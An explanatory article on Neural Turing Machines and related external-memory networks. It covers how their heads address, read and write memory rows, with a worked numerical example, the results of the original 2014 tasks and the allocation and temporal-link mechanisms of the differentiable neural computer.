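# Neural Turing Machines and external memory in neural networks

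## What is external memory, and why would a neural network need it?

A Neural Turing Machine combines a neural network with a separate block of storage, which the network learns to read from and write to. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of Google DeepMind introduced the design in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) and trained it on small tasks such as copying and sorting sequences of binary vectors. The storage is called external memory because it is separate from the network that does the computing. The network accesses it through an addressing step, which calculates which part of the storage to use. Researchers call any network with such a memory a memory-augmented neural network. The part that decides what to read and write is called the controller. Each row of the memory, called a location or slot, holds one vector (a list of numbers).

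Most neural networks in 2014 had no external memory. Looking at where an ordinary network keeps information makes it easier to see what they lacked.

### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the network to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in any number changes the output smoothly. That makes adding a memory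 awkward, because an ordinary table lookup either selects an entry or doesn't, with nothing in between.

A neural network stores information in its weights and its activations. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) describes the weights as long-term memory, which changes slowly during training and encodes general knowledge about the data, and the activations as fleeting short-term memory. A feedforward network, in which values pass once from input to output, loses its activations after every example. An engineer can feed it the last few inputs together, but no amount of training will let a model with a five-step window use an input from six steps ago.

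A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries something forward. At each step it computes a vector of activations, the hidden state, from the current input and the previous hidden state:

h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

Here W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. In principle h can hold traces of inputs from long ago, but training it to do so is hard because the same weights U are applied at every step. If a single unit has a recurrent weight of 0.9 and we ignore the squashing, the influence of an input shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, while with a weight of 1.1 it grows nearly 14,000-fold. The learning signal that backpropagation sends back through the steps vanishes or explodes in the same way.

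Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a recurrent network that gets round the problem by giving each unit an internal state s with a direct link to its own past. In its usual form the update is

s(t) = f(t) ⊙ s(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

where g is the candidate for new content and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes the input gate i and the forget gate f afresh at each step, as numbers between 0 and 1. While f stays at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its content intact. An output gate controls how much of s the rest of the network receives.

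An LSTM stores information in its own units, so adding storage means adding weights. A layer of n cells has 4n² recurrent weights, so going from 100 cells to 200 raises the number from 40,000 to 160,000, and the larger network has to be retrained. An LSTM also has nothing to keep stored items separate from each other. In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) wrote that the memory of recurrent networks is typically too small and not compartmentalised enough to recall facts accurately.

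### What a tape or a RAM chip supplies

Alan Turing's machine of 1936, a mathematical model of computation, keeps its rules separate from its memory. A fixed table of rules controls a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, and the table stays the same length however much the machine writes. An everyday computer has a similar division between its processor and its random-access memory (RAM), but the processor can go directly to any address instead of moving along a tape. Graves and colleagues took the Neural Turing Machine's name and design from these machines. Its controller acts as the processor and its memory as the RAM, and memory locations can be added without adding weights.

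Separate storage also gives a program variables. A procedure that multiplies x by y works for any two numbers because it refers to the places where the numbers are stored. To run it on new data, one puts new values in those places or points the procedure at other places. A network that mixes computation and storage in its weights and activations has no obvious counterpart to these variables. Graves, Wayne and colleagues called this mixing a major liability in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), their *Nature* paper on the differentiable neural computer (DNC), the successor to the Neural Turing Machine. Such networks cannot allocate new storage as a task demands more memory, and they do not easily learn procedures that work regardless of the values involved.

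Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared classical theories of the mind with connectionist ones, which model the mind as a neural network. They held that only the classical theories are committed to representations with combinatorial structure, in the way that a sentence has parts and an order. The 2014 paper on the Neural Turing Machine attributes two criticisms of neural networks to them. The first is that networks cannot do variable-binding, the assignment of a particular item to a particular slot in a structure. For example, anyone who understands "Mary spoke to John" has put Mary in the role of subject and John in the role of object, and could swap them immediately. The second is that networks with fixed-length inputs could not match people at handling structures of varying length.

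Recurrent networks had already largely addressed the problem of length, since they process a sequence one element at a time. Binding was harder, and a memory with locations addresses it directly. The network can write the vector for Mary to one location and the vector for John to another, then overwrite either later without changing any weights.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered this objection by arguing that connectionists had made numerous attempts to represent structure in neural networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Graves and colleagues list earlier researchers who had worked on binding mechanisms, and they grant that a recurrent network can in principle carry out any procedure if properly wired. They argue for external memory on practical grounds, expecting a network with addressable storage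 to find the right wiring more easily.

In their 2016 paper, Graves and colleagues regard the DNC's memory as external because the network behaves the same whatever the memory's size, as long as the memory is not full. An LSTM's state is not external in this sense, because adding cells produces a different network. A DNC can learn a task with a memory of one size and move to a larger one without retraining, although the paper's experiments never needed more than 512 locations.

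### Attention, the transformer and its cache

A computer reads from one address, and gradient descent cannot improve an all-or-nothing choice. Attention instead reads from every location at once, in different amounts. In the common vocabulary, described in *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025), each stored item has a key, used to find it, and a value, which is its content. The query is the vector used to search the keys. Gershman, Fiete and Irie compare the keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but contains no information about it.

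The calculation first compares the query with each key, most simply by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, to give a score sᵢ for item i. A softmax then turns the scores into a weighting, a set of non-negative numbers that here sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The read returns the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. If three stored items score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the result is mostly the value of the best match, with a little of the others. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust whatever produced the queries, keys and values.

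The same formula shows that the test for "external" holds only over a range of memory sizes. Suppose the right item scores 10 and every other location scores 0. The right location gets 98% of the weight among 512 locations but only 2% among a million, where the read returns mostly noise. A very large memory needs a larger gap between the right score and the others, or a rule that discards poor matches before the softmax.

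The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, applies attention to its own input. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In each attention layer, the transformer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores how well each token's query matches the keys of that token and earlier ones by taking their dot products. It then divides the scores by the square root of the key's length (the count of numbers in it) and applies a softmax to turn them into weights. The weighted sum of the values lets each token draw on the earlier tokens that match it. The text the model can attend to directly at one time is its context window.

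As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them. The cache is much like an external memory because it grows with every token and needs no new weights. But it covers only the context window, the model does not ordinarily revise its entries, and the total computation for full attention grows with the square of the text's length.

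Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They average the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then take the exponential of that average. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely options.

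### Who writes, when, and in what form

External memories differ in what or who writes the contents (gradient descent, a fixed rule, the network itself, or a person), when the writing happens (during training or while the model is in use), and whether the contents are vectors or text. A person can read and edit stored text, whereas vectors need decoding. Vectors also depend on the network that made them, so they become outdated when the weights that produce them change. Weston and colleagues therefore kept the sentences in their memory as text during training, while the weights that turn words into vectors were still changing.

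Memory Networks became public just before the Neural Turing Machine. In the basic version, a fixed rule puts each incoming sentence into the next free slot and leaves the old slots unchanged, both in training and in use. The network learns how to read from these slots. For example, a story might say that Joe picks up some milk, travels to the office and leaves the milk there, and the network is then asked where the milk is now. It scores all the stored sentences against the question and picks the best, "Joe left the milk". It then searches again using both the question and that sentence, finds "Joe travelled to the office", and outputs "office".

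The design held up to 14 million sentences, while the early Neural Turing Machine had 128 memory locations. On a large question-answering task it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82, against 0.73 for the better of two earlier systems. It scored only 0.72 with learned vectors alone and needed exact word matches to reach 0.82. Picking the single best sentence is not a differentiable step, so training required labels for every question that marked the sentences supporting the answer.

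Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for those labels by using a softmax read. The question becomes a query vector u, a read over the stored sentences returns a vector o, and the model reads again with u + o as the new query. Each read is called a "hop". On synthetic questions that require two supporting facts, the error rate fell from 62% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 14% with three, while an LSTM got 80% wrong. Across all twenty types of question in the test set, with 1,000 training examples of each, the mean error was 12.6%, against 6.7% for a Memory Network that had the labels. With 10,000 examples of each, the errors were 4.2% and 3.2%, so the labels helped more when data was scarce. On some tasks, training could fail badly depending on the random starting weights, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues repeated each training ten times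 and kept the run with the lowest training error.

Neither system rewrites what it has stored. Weston and colleagues describe a general scheme that allows a component to update old memories and a forgetting rule to overwrite the least useful slot, but they had not tried the forgetting rule.

Earlier associative memories changed their contents with every new item, but they blended the items together. In Kohonen's version, a fixed rule multiplies each key by its value and adds the product to one shared matrix. Multiplying a query by the matrix then recovers a mixture of the values whose keys resemble it. Hopfield's 1982 network uses the same pattern as key and value, so a damaged copy of a pattern can retrieve the whole. Kanerva's sparse distributed memory assigns items to random, fixed addresses and replaces the softmax with a threshold. Gershman and colleagues describe all of these models,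 and the transformer's attention, in one scheme of queries, keys and values. Weston and colleagues observe that the older models generally lack compartments; the contents are spread across all the network's weights, so there is no single entry to replace.

A few systems of the early 1990s let a network control what it wrote to memory. In 1992, Das and colleagues built one that used differentiable operations to push items onto a stack and pop them off, though a stack gives access only to its top item. The Neural Turing Machine extends that control to a whole array of memory locations, each of which holds a vector. At every step while the model runs, its controller determines which locations to change, what to erase from them and what to add.

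## How does a Neural Turing Machine find, read and write a location?

At each time step, the controller of a Neural Turing Machine receives the current input and the vector that the machine last read from memory. From these it computes an output and a set of numbers that control the memory. Graves and colleagues call the numbers that control a single read or write a "head", after the moving head of Turing's machine. A controller can have several read heads and several write heads. Each head produces a weighting over all the rows of memory, with entries that add up to 1, and acts on each row in proportion to its weight, whereas the head of a Turing machine sits over a single cell.

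In the formulas, Mₜ is the memory at step t. It has N rows of D numbers each, and Mₜ(i) is row i. The 2014 experiments used 128 rows of 20 numbers.

### Reading and writing

A read returns the weighted sum of the rows:

rₜ = Σᵢ wₜ(i) Mₜ(i)

If the weighting puts 1 on a single row, the read returns that row exactly. If it puts 0.5 on each of two rows, the read returns their average, which may resemble neither.

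A write consists of an erase followed by an add. The head supplies an erase vector e, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector a, both as long as a row:

M̃ₜ(i) = Mₜ₋₁(i) ⊙ [1 − wₜ(i) e]

Mₜ(i) = M̃ₜ(i) + wₜ(i) a

The erase step sets an entry to zero only if the row's weight and the matching entry of e are both 1. If either is 0, the erase step leaves the entry unchanged. Because e and a have a separate number for each entry in a row, a head can change part of a row without changing the rest.

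The split between erasing and adding comes from the gates of the LSTM. The erase vector e acts like the forget gate, and the add vector a supplies new content as the input gate does, but the weighting directs both to particular rows. Without the erase, new content would be added to the old. When every entry of e is 1, the row becomes (1 − w) times its old contents plus w times a, which is how *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) describes the write. Separate vectors also let the head add without erasing, which is useful for keeping a running count.

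If there are several write heads, all the erasures come before all the additions. Within each step, the order of the heads doesn't matter, because erasing multiplies the memory values and writing adds to them, and each operation gives the same result in any order.

The 2014 equations are slightly unclear about the order of events within a step. They compare a head's key with the rows of Mₜ, but Mₜ does not exist until the write head has written to memory. In *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Taguchi and Tsuruoka, 2018), the write head searches the old memory and the read heads search the updated one. In *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (Deleu and Dureau, 2016), the model reads first, passes the result to the controller and then writes.

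### From a key to a weighting

A head can find a row by its content (content-based addressing) or by its position (location-based addressing). Searching by content works when the controller can produce a rough copy of part of the row's content. It works badly for a variable, whose content could be anything. Graves and colleagues point out that content-based addressing is in principle more general, because a row's content could include its position. They still built in location-based addressing because they found it essential for some kinds of generalisation.

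Each head produces five controls: a key k, a key strength β, an interpolation gate g, a shift weighting s and a sharpening exponent γ. With rows of 20 numbers and three permitted shifts, a read head produces 26 numbers. A write head produces 66 because it also needs an erase vector e and an add vector a. These counts don't depend on the number of rows N, so adding rows requires no extra weights.

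The calculation has four stages. To illustrate them, suppose rows 0 to 3 of the memory hold (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the head searches for the key (0, 1).

**Content match.** The head compares its key with every row by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by their lengths:

K[u, v] = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Dividing by the lengths stops a row from winning merely because its numbers are large. A softmax then turns the similarities into a content weighting c:

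c(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)])

The similarities of the four rows are 0, 1, 0.707 and 0. Multiplying each by β, which is 5, and taking the exponential gives 1, 148.4, 34.3 and 1. Dividing these by their sum, 184.7, gives a content weighting of about 0.005, 0.803, 0.186 and 0.005.

The key strength β is needed because cosine similarity can never exceed 1, so the similarity scores alone can't concentrate the weight on one row. With β at 1, the same rows would get weights of 0.148, 0.403, 0.301 and 0.148, and the read would blend all four. In a memory of 128 rows where one matches perfectly and the rest score 0, a β of 1 gives the matching row only 2% of the weight, while a β of 7 gives it about 90%.

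**Interpolation.** The gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes the content weighting with the weighting that the same head used at the previous step:

b(i) = g c(i) + (1 − g) wₜ₋₁(i)

The head's previous position has no effect when g = 1, and the key has no effect when g = 0. In the example g is 1, so b equals c.

Without this stage, a head could not continue from its last position. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) illustrates the difference.

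In that paper's read formula, the shift acts directly on the content weighting, so the read head can reach a matching location or one of its neighbours, but it cannot move step by step through the memory from its previous location.

**Shift.** The shift weighting s says how strongly to move by each permitted distance, for example −1, 0 or +1, and its entries add up to 1. The head applies it by circular convolution:

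v(i) = Σⱼ b(j) s(i − j)

The row numbers wrap round, so the row after the last is row 0. If s is 1 for a shift of +1 and 0 for every other shift, each weight moves to the next row, and the weights in the example become 0.005, 0.005, 0.803 and 0.186. Most of the weight has moved from row 1, which matched the key, to row 2. Without the shift, a head could reach a neighbouring row only if the network had learned to store position markers in the rows and search for them.

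Graves and colleagues also tried having the controller produce the shift as a single number. A value of 6.7 means a shift of 6 with weight 0.3 and a shift of 7 with weight 0.7.

**Sharpening.** A softmax never gives exactly 0 or 1, so a shift usually smears the weighting a little. Shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 turn a single point into a blur over three rows. After ten such shifts in a large memory, the largest weight is down to about 0.29. To counter this, the head raises each weight to the power γ, which is at least 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

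wₜ(i) = v(i)^γ / Σⱼ v(j)^γ

With γ at 2, the smeared weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015. If the head sharpens after every shift, the largest weight stays near 0.96. Sharpening increases the largest weight even when it is on the wrong row, and it cannot separate two rows with equal weights.

In the example, squaring and rescaling leaves about 0.949 on row 2 and 0.051 on row 3.

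| | Row 0: (1, 0) | Row 1: (0, 1) | Row 2: (1, 1) | Row 3: (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the key | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Content weighting, β = 5 | 0.005 | 0.803 | 0.186 | 0.005 |
| After interpolation, g = 1 | 0.005 | 0.803 | 0.186 | 0.005 |
| After a shift of +1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.803 | 0.186 |
| After sharpening, γ = 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.949 | 0.051 |

### Finishing the example

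The read vector is approximately 0.949 × (1, 1) + 0.051 × (−1, 0), or about (0.90, 0.95). This is close to the contents of row 2, shifted slightly toward those of row 3.

Suppose a write head has the same weighting and has to change the first number in row 2 from 1 to 0.5. It uses an erase vector of (1, 0) and an add vector of (0.5, 0). The erase step multiplies the first entry of row 2 by 1 − 0.949, which leaves 0.051, and the add step adds 0.949 × 0.5, or 0.475. Row 2 becomes about (0.525, 1) instead of (0.5, 1).

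Row 3 also changes, although it was not the head's target. The erase changes its first entry from −1 to −0.949, and the add then changes it to −0.924. Rows 0 and 1 barely change. If the machine read again with the same weighting after this write, it would get about (0.45, 0.95), so the value read depends on whether an implementation reads or writes first.

Small stray writes like these add up. If a write head leaves a weight of 0.05 on a row at every step and erases fully each time, the row keeps only 0.6% of its original contents after 100 steps. Sharpening therefore protects stored data as well as making reads more exact.

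### Jumping and stepping

The gate and the shift together give a head three ways to move. With the gate at 1 and no shift, the head jumps to the row that best matches the key. With the gate at 1 and a shift, it jumps to that row and then shifts, as in the example, so it can find a block of data and pick out an element inside it. With the gate at 0, the key has no effect and the head shifts from its previous position, so it can go through a list one row at a time.

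With the gate at 0, another shift of +1 and γ still at 2, the head in the example puts about 0.997 of its weight on row 3 and 0.003 on row 0. Row 0 gets some weight because the memory is circular. A write head that moves past the last row returns to the first and can overwrite what it stored there.

Deleu and Dureau trained a Neural Turing Machine to recognise balanced strings of parentheses, and it relied almost entirely on stepping. Its read head moved one way at each opening parenthesis and back at each closing one. The machine wrote almost nothing to memory and used the position of the head to keep count.

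Stepping from row to row, without searching by content, can be enough for tasks with orderly data. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, removed the content match, the gate and the learned sharpening, so that heads start on the first row and can only step or stay. When the trained model runs, it sets very small shift weights to zero, which limits the blur that shifting causes. On six tasks, including reversing a string and adding binary numbers, the best runs of this version and of the full machine were both perfect on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. However, none of these tasks requires finding an item by its content, and the simplified version also has a different controller and write rule, so the results don't show how much each removed stage would matter on other tasks.

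### What the equations leave open

*Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) lists several choices that the 2014 equations do not specify, including how to keep the controls within their permitted ranges. Collier and Beel apply tanh (values from −1 to 1) to the key and the add vector, a sigmoid to the gate and the erase vector, and a softmax to the shift. They use softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), which is always positive, for β, and softplus plus 1 for γ.

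Another choice is what the memory holds at the start. Collier and Beel compared three options, and their network learned fastest when every entry was filled with 0.000001. When copying a sequence, it reached near-zero error about 3.5 times as fast as it did with learned starting contents, and with random contents it did not get there in the time allowed. If all the rows are identical, however, the content match gives them equal weight, so the location of the first write has to be set another way. Collier and Beel let the network learn each head's initial weighting, while Faria and Candido Junior put all the initial weight on the first row.

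Cosine similarity also fails for a row of zeros, because it divides by the row's length, which is zero. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) avoids this by adding a small constant. Sharpening can also cause a division by zero. If 128 rows share the weight equally and γ is 22, each weight becomes 2⁻¹⁵⁴, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number. The computer rounds every term to zero and then divides zero by zero. Faria and Candido Junior avoid this by doing the calculation with logarithms.

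### Why blurred access makes the machine trainable

If a head used only the best-matching row, a small change to the key would usually select the same row and leave the output unchanged, so training would have no gradient to follow. Olah and Carter explain that a weighting over the rows lets the machine learn which location to choose.

Suppose the right answer in the example was in row 3. Moving a little weight from row 2 to row 3 changes the read vector by that amount times (−2, −1), which is row 3 minus row 2. Backpropagation calculates whether this would lower the loss, then traces the effect back through the exponent, the shift, the gate, the key strength and the key to the controller's weights.

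The same calculation carries the learning signal back through time, from a read to the earlier write that stored the data. At each step in between, the erase multiplies an entry by 1 − w(i)e. If no head writes to a row, this factor is exactly 1, so neither the stored number nor the learning signal fades. An LSTM cell behaves much the same way when its forget gate is 1.

The learning signal that reaches the addressing through a row is proportional to the row's weight. In the example, row 0 has a weight of 0.00004, so it has almost no influence on which rows the head learns to select. A sharp weighting keeps stored items separate, but a head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong row early in training gets little signal about the right one.

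Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, used definite moves instead. Their heads move by −1, 0 or +1, chosen at random with probabilities that the controller sets. Backpropagation can still train the controller in what to write, but not in where to move, so they used Reinforce, an algorithm that tries out sequences of moves and makes the ones that lead to good results more likely. Its gradient estimates vary widely from one trial to the next. They needed three techniques to reduce that variation, and the model was still hard to train and solved only fairly simple problems. However, a definite move accesses only a small part of the memory, whereas the computation needed for blurred access grows with the number of rows.

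### Feedforward or recurrent controller

Graves and colleagues consider the type of controller perhaps the most significant choice in the design. A recurrent controller, such as an LSTM, has its own hidden state, which they compare to the registers of a processor that keeps most of its data in RAM. A feedforward controller has no such state, but Collier and Beel note that the machine is still recurrent because its memory persists from step to step. A feedforward controller can also imitate a recurrent one by reading and writing the same memory row at every step.

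For the copying task, with 100 controller units and the same memory, the feedforward version had 17,162 parameters and the LSTM version had 67,561. But the feedforward version can combine only as many stored vectors in one step as it has read heads. It can transform a single vector with one head, but needs two heads to compare a pair. A recurrent controller can read one vector, keep it in its hidden state and read the other at the next step.

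Graves and colleagues also note that a feedforward controller often makes the machine easier to interpret, because its reads and writes are usually easier to follow than the hidden state of a recurrent network. Taguchi and Tsuruoka later trained ten machines with LSTM controllers to copy sequences. Some learned poorly, and these got part of the output right without reading from the rows where they had written the data. They were using the LSTM's own small memory, which can't be seen by watching only the heads.

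Taguchi and Tsuruoka responded with a controller whose recurrent state controls the heads but does not feed directly into the output. All ten machines with the LSTM form of this controller learned to copy. But a version built on a simpler recurrent network did worse than its ordinary counterpart at reversing a sequence.

A feedforward controller has no hidden state to carry information between steps, but the machine can still keep information in the memory rows and in each head's previous weighting. Deleu and Dureau's parenthesis counter, which had a feedforward controller, kept its count in the head weightings. Following such a machine therefore requires recording the positions of the heads as well as the contents of the memory.

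## What did the first memory machines learn to do?

In 2014, Graves and colleagues tested the Neural Turing Machine on five small tasks. They wanted it to learn compact procedures that would work on inputs longer than any in training. A network that has only adapted to lists of up to 20 items will probably fail on a list of 30, whereas the procedure "store each item, then read them out" works for any list that fits in the memory.

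"Neural Turing Machines" compared three networks: a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller, one with an LSTM controller, and a three-layer LSTM without external memory. All three learned from randomly generated inputs paired with the correct outputs. The researchers reset the memory and hidden state before each sequence, so only the weights carried over from one sequence to the next.

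### Copying a sequence

In the copy task, the network receives between 1 and 20 random vectors of eight bits each, followed by an end marker. It then has to output the same vectors in order, with no further input. Both versions of the machine learned the task much faster than the plain LSTM and ended with a lower error, although the LSTM had nearly 80 times as many parameters as the feedforward version of the machine.

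The gap between the Neural Turing Machine and the plain LSTM widened on longer sequences. With no extra training, the Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120, it made a few more small errors and one serious one: it output the same vector twice, which pushed every later vector back by one place, so the copy scored badly despite being nearly correct. The LSTM was almost perfect up to 20 vectors, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond that. As the sequences grew longer, it also got fewer vectors right at the beginning.

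The machine could not have copied sequences much longer than 120, because its circular memory had only 128 rows. The evidence on long copies is also limited to one test sequence at each length, with no average error rate.

To see how the machine did it, Graves and colleagues plotted the weightings of its heads during a test sequence. The write head put nearly all its weight on one row and moved along by one row at each step. The read head then visited the same rows in the same order, and the vectors it read matched the ones the write head had added. They summarised this behaviour as a program, which in plain words runs as follows:

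1. Go to a starting row.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector to the current row and move forward one row.
3. Go back to the starting row.
4. Output the contents of the current row, move forward one row, and keep doing this.

The machine returns to the start by searching for the content stored there, and moves along the rows by shifting. It could handle long sequences because each shift starts from the head's previous position, so the same step works at row 5 and at row 50. Sharpening keeps the head's focus from gradually spreading across neighboring rows.

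### Repeating, recalling, counting and sorting

The repeat copy task adds a loop to copying. The network receives a sequence of 1 to 10 vectors and a number from 1 to 10, and has to output the sequence that many times and then emit an end marker. Both the machine and the plain LSTM solved this perfectly within the training range. When the sequence was twice as long, the machine was still almost perfect and the LSTM failed. When the number of repeats doubled, the machine still copied fairly accurately but could not keep track of how many repeats it had completed, and it emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues attributed this to supplying the count as a single number on a fixed scale, which does not easily extend to values outside the training range.

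In the associative recall task, the network receives a list of 2 to 6 items, each made up of three six-bit vectors. It then receives one of them again and has to output the item that came next. The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error after about 30,000 training sequences, while the plain LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feedforward controller, the machine was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest in training, and its average error on 15 items was below one bit per sequence.

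The memory plots showed a method that the machine had learned from examples alone. At the end of each item, the machine wrote an extra vector that summarised the whole item. When the query arrived, it computed the same summary again, searched the memory for it and shifted forward by one row, where the next item began. This is the jump-and-shift movement that the addressing system allows.

The fourth task, dynamic n-grams, required the network to keep statistics. Each training sequence had 200 bits, and the probability that the next bit was 1 depended on the previous five. There are 32 possible runs of five bits, and the researchers drew a new set of 32 probabilities for every sequence, so the network could not store them in its weights. The best possible prediction is

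P(next bit is 1) = (N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

where N₁ and N₀ count the ones and zeros that have followed the same five bits so far. After three ones and one zero, for example, it gives 0.7. The machine did slightly but significantly better than the LSTM and never quite reached this optimum. It seemed to use a separate row as a counter for each run of five bits. One of its clear mistakes came from going to the wrong row: the previous five bits were 01101, but it seemed to use the row for 01111.

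In the last task, priority sort, the input was 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and the target was the 16 vectors with the highest priorities, in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the machine would learn heap sort, a standard method that works by repeated comparisons. Instead, the machine appeared to calculate a row from each priority, write the vector there, and then read the rows in order. A linear function of the priority closely predicted the write positions. This method suits priorities spread evenly over a known range, as they were here, but it would send two vectors with nearly equal priorities to nearly the same row. Both versions of the machine did much better than the LSTM, but the feedforward version needed eight read and eight write heads for its best results.

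On most tasks the machines had far fewer parameters than the LSTMs they beat, but on sorting the feedforward machine had more.

| Task | Machine, feedforward controller | Machine, LSTM controller | Plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17,162 | 67,561 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 16,712 | 66,111 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 146,845 | 70,330 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic n-grams | 14,656 | 61,749 | 331,905 |
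| Priority sort | 508,305 | 269,038 | 384,424 |

*Number of parameters in each network*

These results show that gradient descent can find a short, reusable procedure, but not that it does so reliably. According to *Modular Neural Computer* (2026), the solutions this family of machines learns often depend heavily on the training process and may fail on inputs longer than those in training. But in a later system, described in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a controller with 4,335 parameters and an unbounded external memory trained on inputs of at most 5 symbols, then handled inputs of up to 500 symbols, the test limit, on all ten tasks in one set.

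### What the differentiable neural computer changed

By 2016, Graves and colleagues had identified three drawbacks in how the Neural Turing Machine manages its rows. It stores a sequence in neighbouring rows, but nothing prevents one block of rows from overlapping another. It has no way to mark a row as free, so it cannot reuse space during a long input. And if the write head jumps to another part of the memory, the read head cannot recover the order of the writes before and after the jump.

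The differentiable neural computer (DNC) keeps the content search and the erase-then-add write but drops the shift. Its write head can write to an unused row, and its read heads can follow a record of the order in which the network wrote. At each step the DNC writes before it reads, and what it reads contributes directly to that step's output.

To find unused rows, the network keeps a usage number u(i) between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing to a row raises its usage. The only thing that lowers it is a free gate f, one for each read head, by which the controller can release the row that the head has just read. Let w be the write weighting, and let qₕ be the weighting of read head h at the previous step. The share of each row that the network retains is

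ψₜ(i) = Πₕ [1 − fₕ qₕ(i)]

and the usage is

uₜ(i) = [uₜ₋₁(i) + wₜ₋₁(i) − uₜ₋₁(i) wₜ₋₁(i)] ψₜ(i)

If a row has a usage of 0.5 and receives a write with weight 0.8, its usage rises to 0.9. If a read head then reads that row with full weight and its free gate is 1, ψ is 0 and the usage drops to 0.

The network next sorts the rows from least used to most used. Call them φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The allocation weighting a gives each row its own unused share, multiplied by the usages of all the emptier rows:

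a(φⱼ) = [1 − u(φⱼ)] × u(φ₁) × u(φ₂) × … × u(φⱼ₋₁)

Four rows with usages of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 get allocation weights of 0.9, 0.05, 0.005 and 0, so nearly all of the new data goes to the least-used row. If every usage is 1, every allocation weight is 0, and the controller has to free a row before it can allocate one. Computing these weights requires sorting the rows by usage, which is not a smooth operation because two rows can suddenly swap places. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they calculated gradients, and this did not seem to affect learning.

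Two gates then decide where the write goes:

wₜ(i) = gʷ [gᵃ aₜ(i) + (1 − gᵃ) cₜ(i)]

Here c is the content weighting for the write head's key. When the allocation gate gᵃ is 1, the head writes to an unused row, and when it is 0, the head updates a row whose contents match the key. When the write gate gʷ is 0, the head writes nothing, which protects the memory from the small stray writes that damage stored data in the older machine.

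The record of writing order is a table L, called the temporal link matrix, with one line and one column for every memory row. L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i straight after row j. To fill it in, the network keeps a second weighting p that marks the row it wrote to most recently:

pₜ(i) = [1 − Σⱼ wₜ(j)] pₜ₋₁(i) + wₜ(i)

Lₜ(i, j) = [1 − wₜ(i) − wₜ(j)] Lₜ₋₁(i, j) + wₜ(i) pₜ₋₁(j)

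The entries L(i, i) stay at 0, because following a link from a row to itself would only return to the same row. Suppose the network writes with full weight to row 5, then row 2, then row 7. The second write sets L(2, 5) to 1, and the third sets L(7, 2) to 1. If the network writes nothing for a few steps in between, p and L stay the same, so the gap doesn't affect the links. If it later overwrites row 2, the first part of the formula removes the old links into and out of that row.

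A read head uses L to move forward or backward from its previous weighting q:

forward(i) = Σⱼ Lₜ(i, j) qₜ₋₁(j)

backward(i) = Σⱼ Lₜ(j, i) qₜ₋₁(j)

In the example, a head on row 5 moves forward to row 2 and then to row 7, although the rows are not neighbours. The controller blends these two weightings with a content search, using three non-negative numbers π that add up to 1:

qₜ(i) = π₁ backward(i) + π₂ cₜ(i) + π₃ forward(i)

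With 512 rows, the link matrix L has 262,144 entries. Graves and colleagues also tried keeping only the few largest links for each row and saw no loss in performance.

### Do the new parts work?

Graves and colleagues tested the new parts separately on copying tasks. To test reuse, they gave a DNC only 10 rows and had it copy ten sequences in turn, 50 vectors in all. It freed each row right after reading it and reused the rows for the next sequence. To test the links, they trained networks with and without the link matrix to copy sequences of up to 100 vectors, and the ones without it had trouble recovering the right order. Both tests used a feedforward controller, so the data had to go through the memory.

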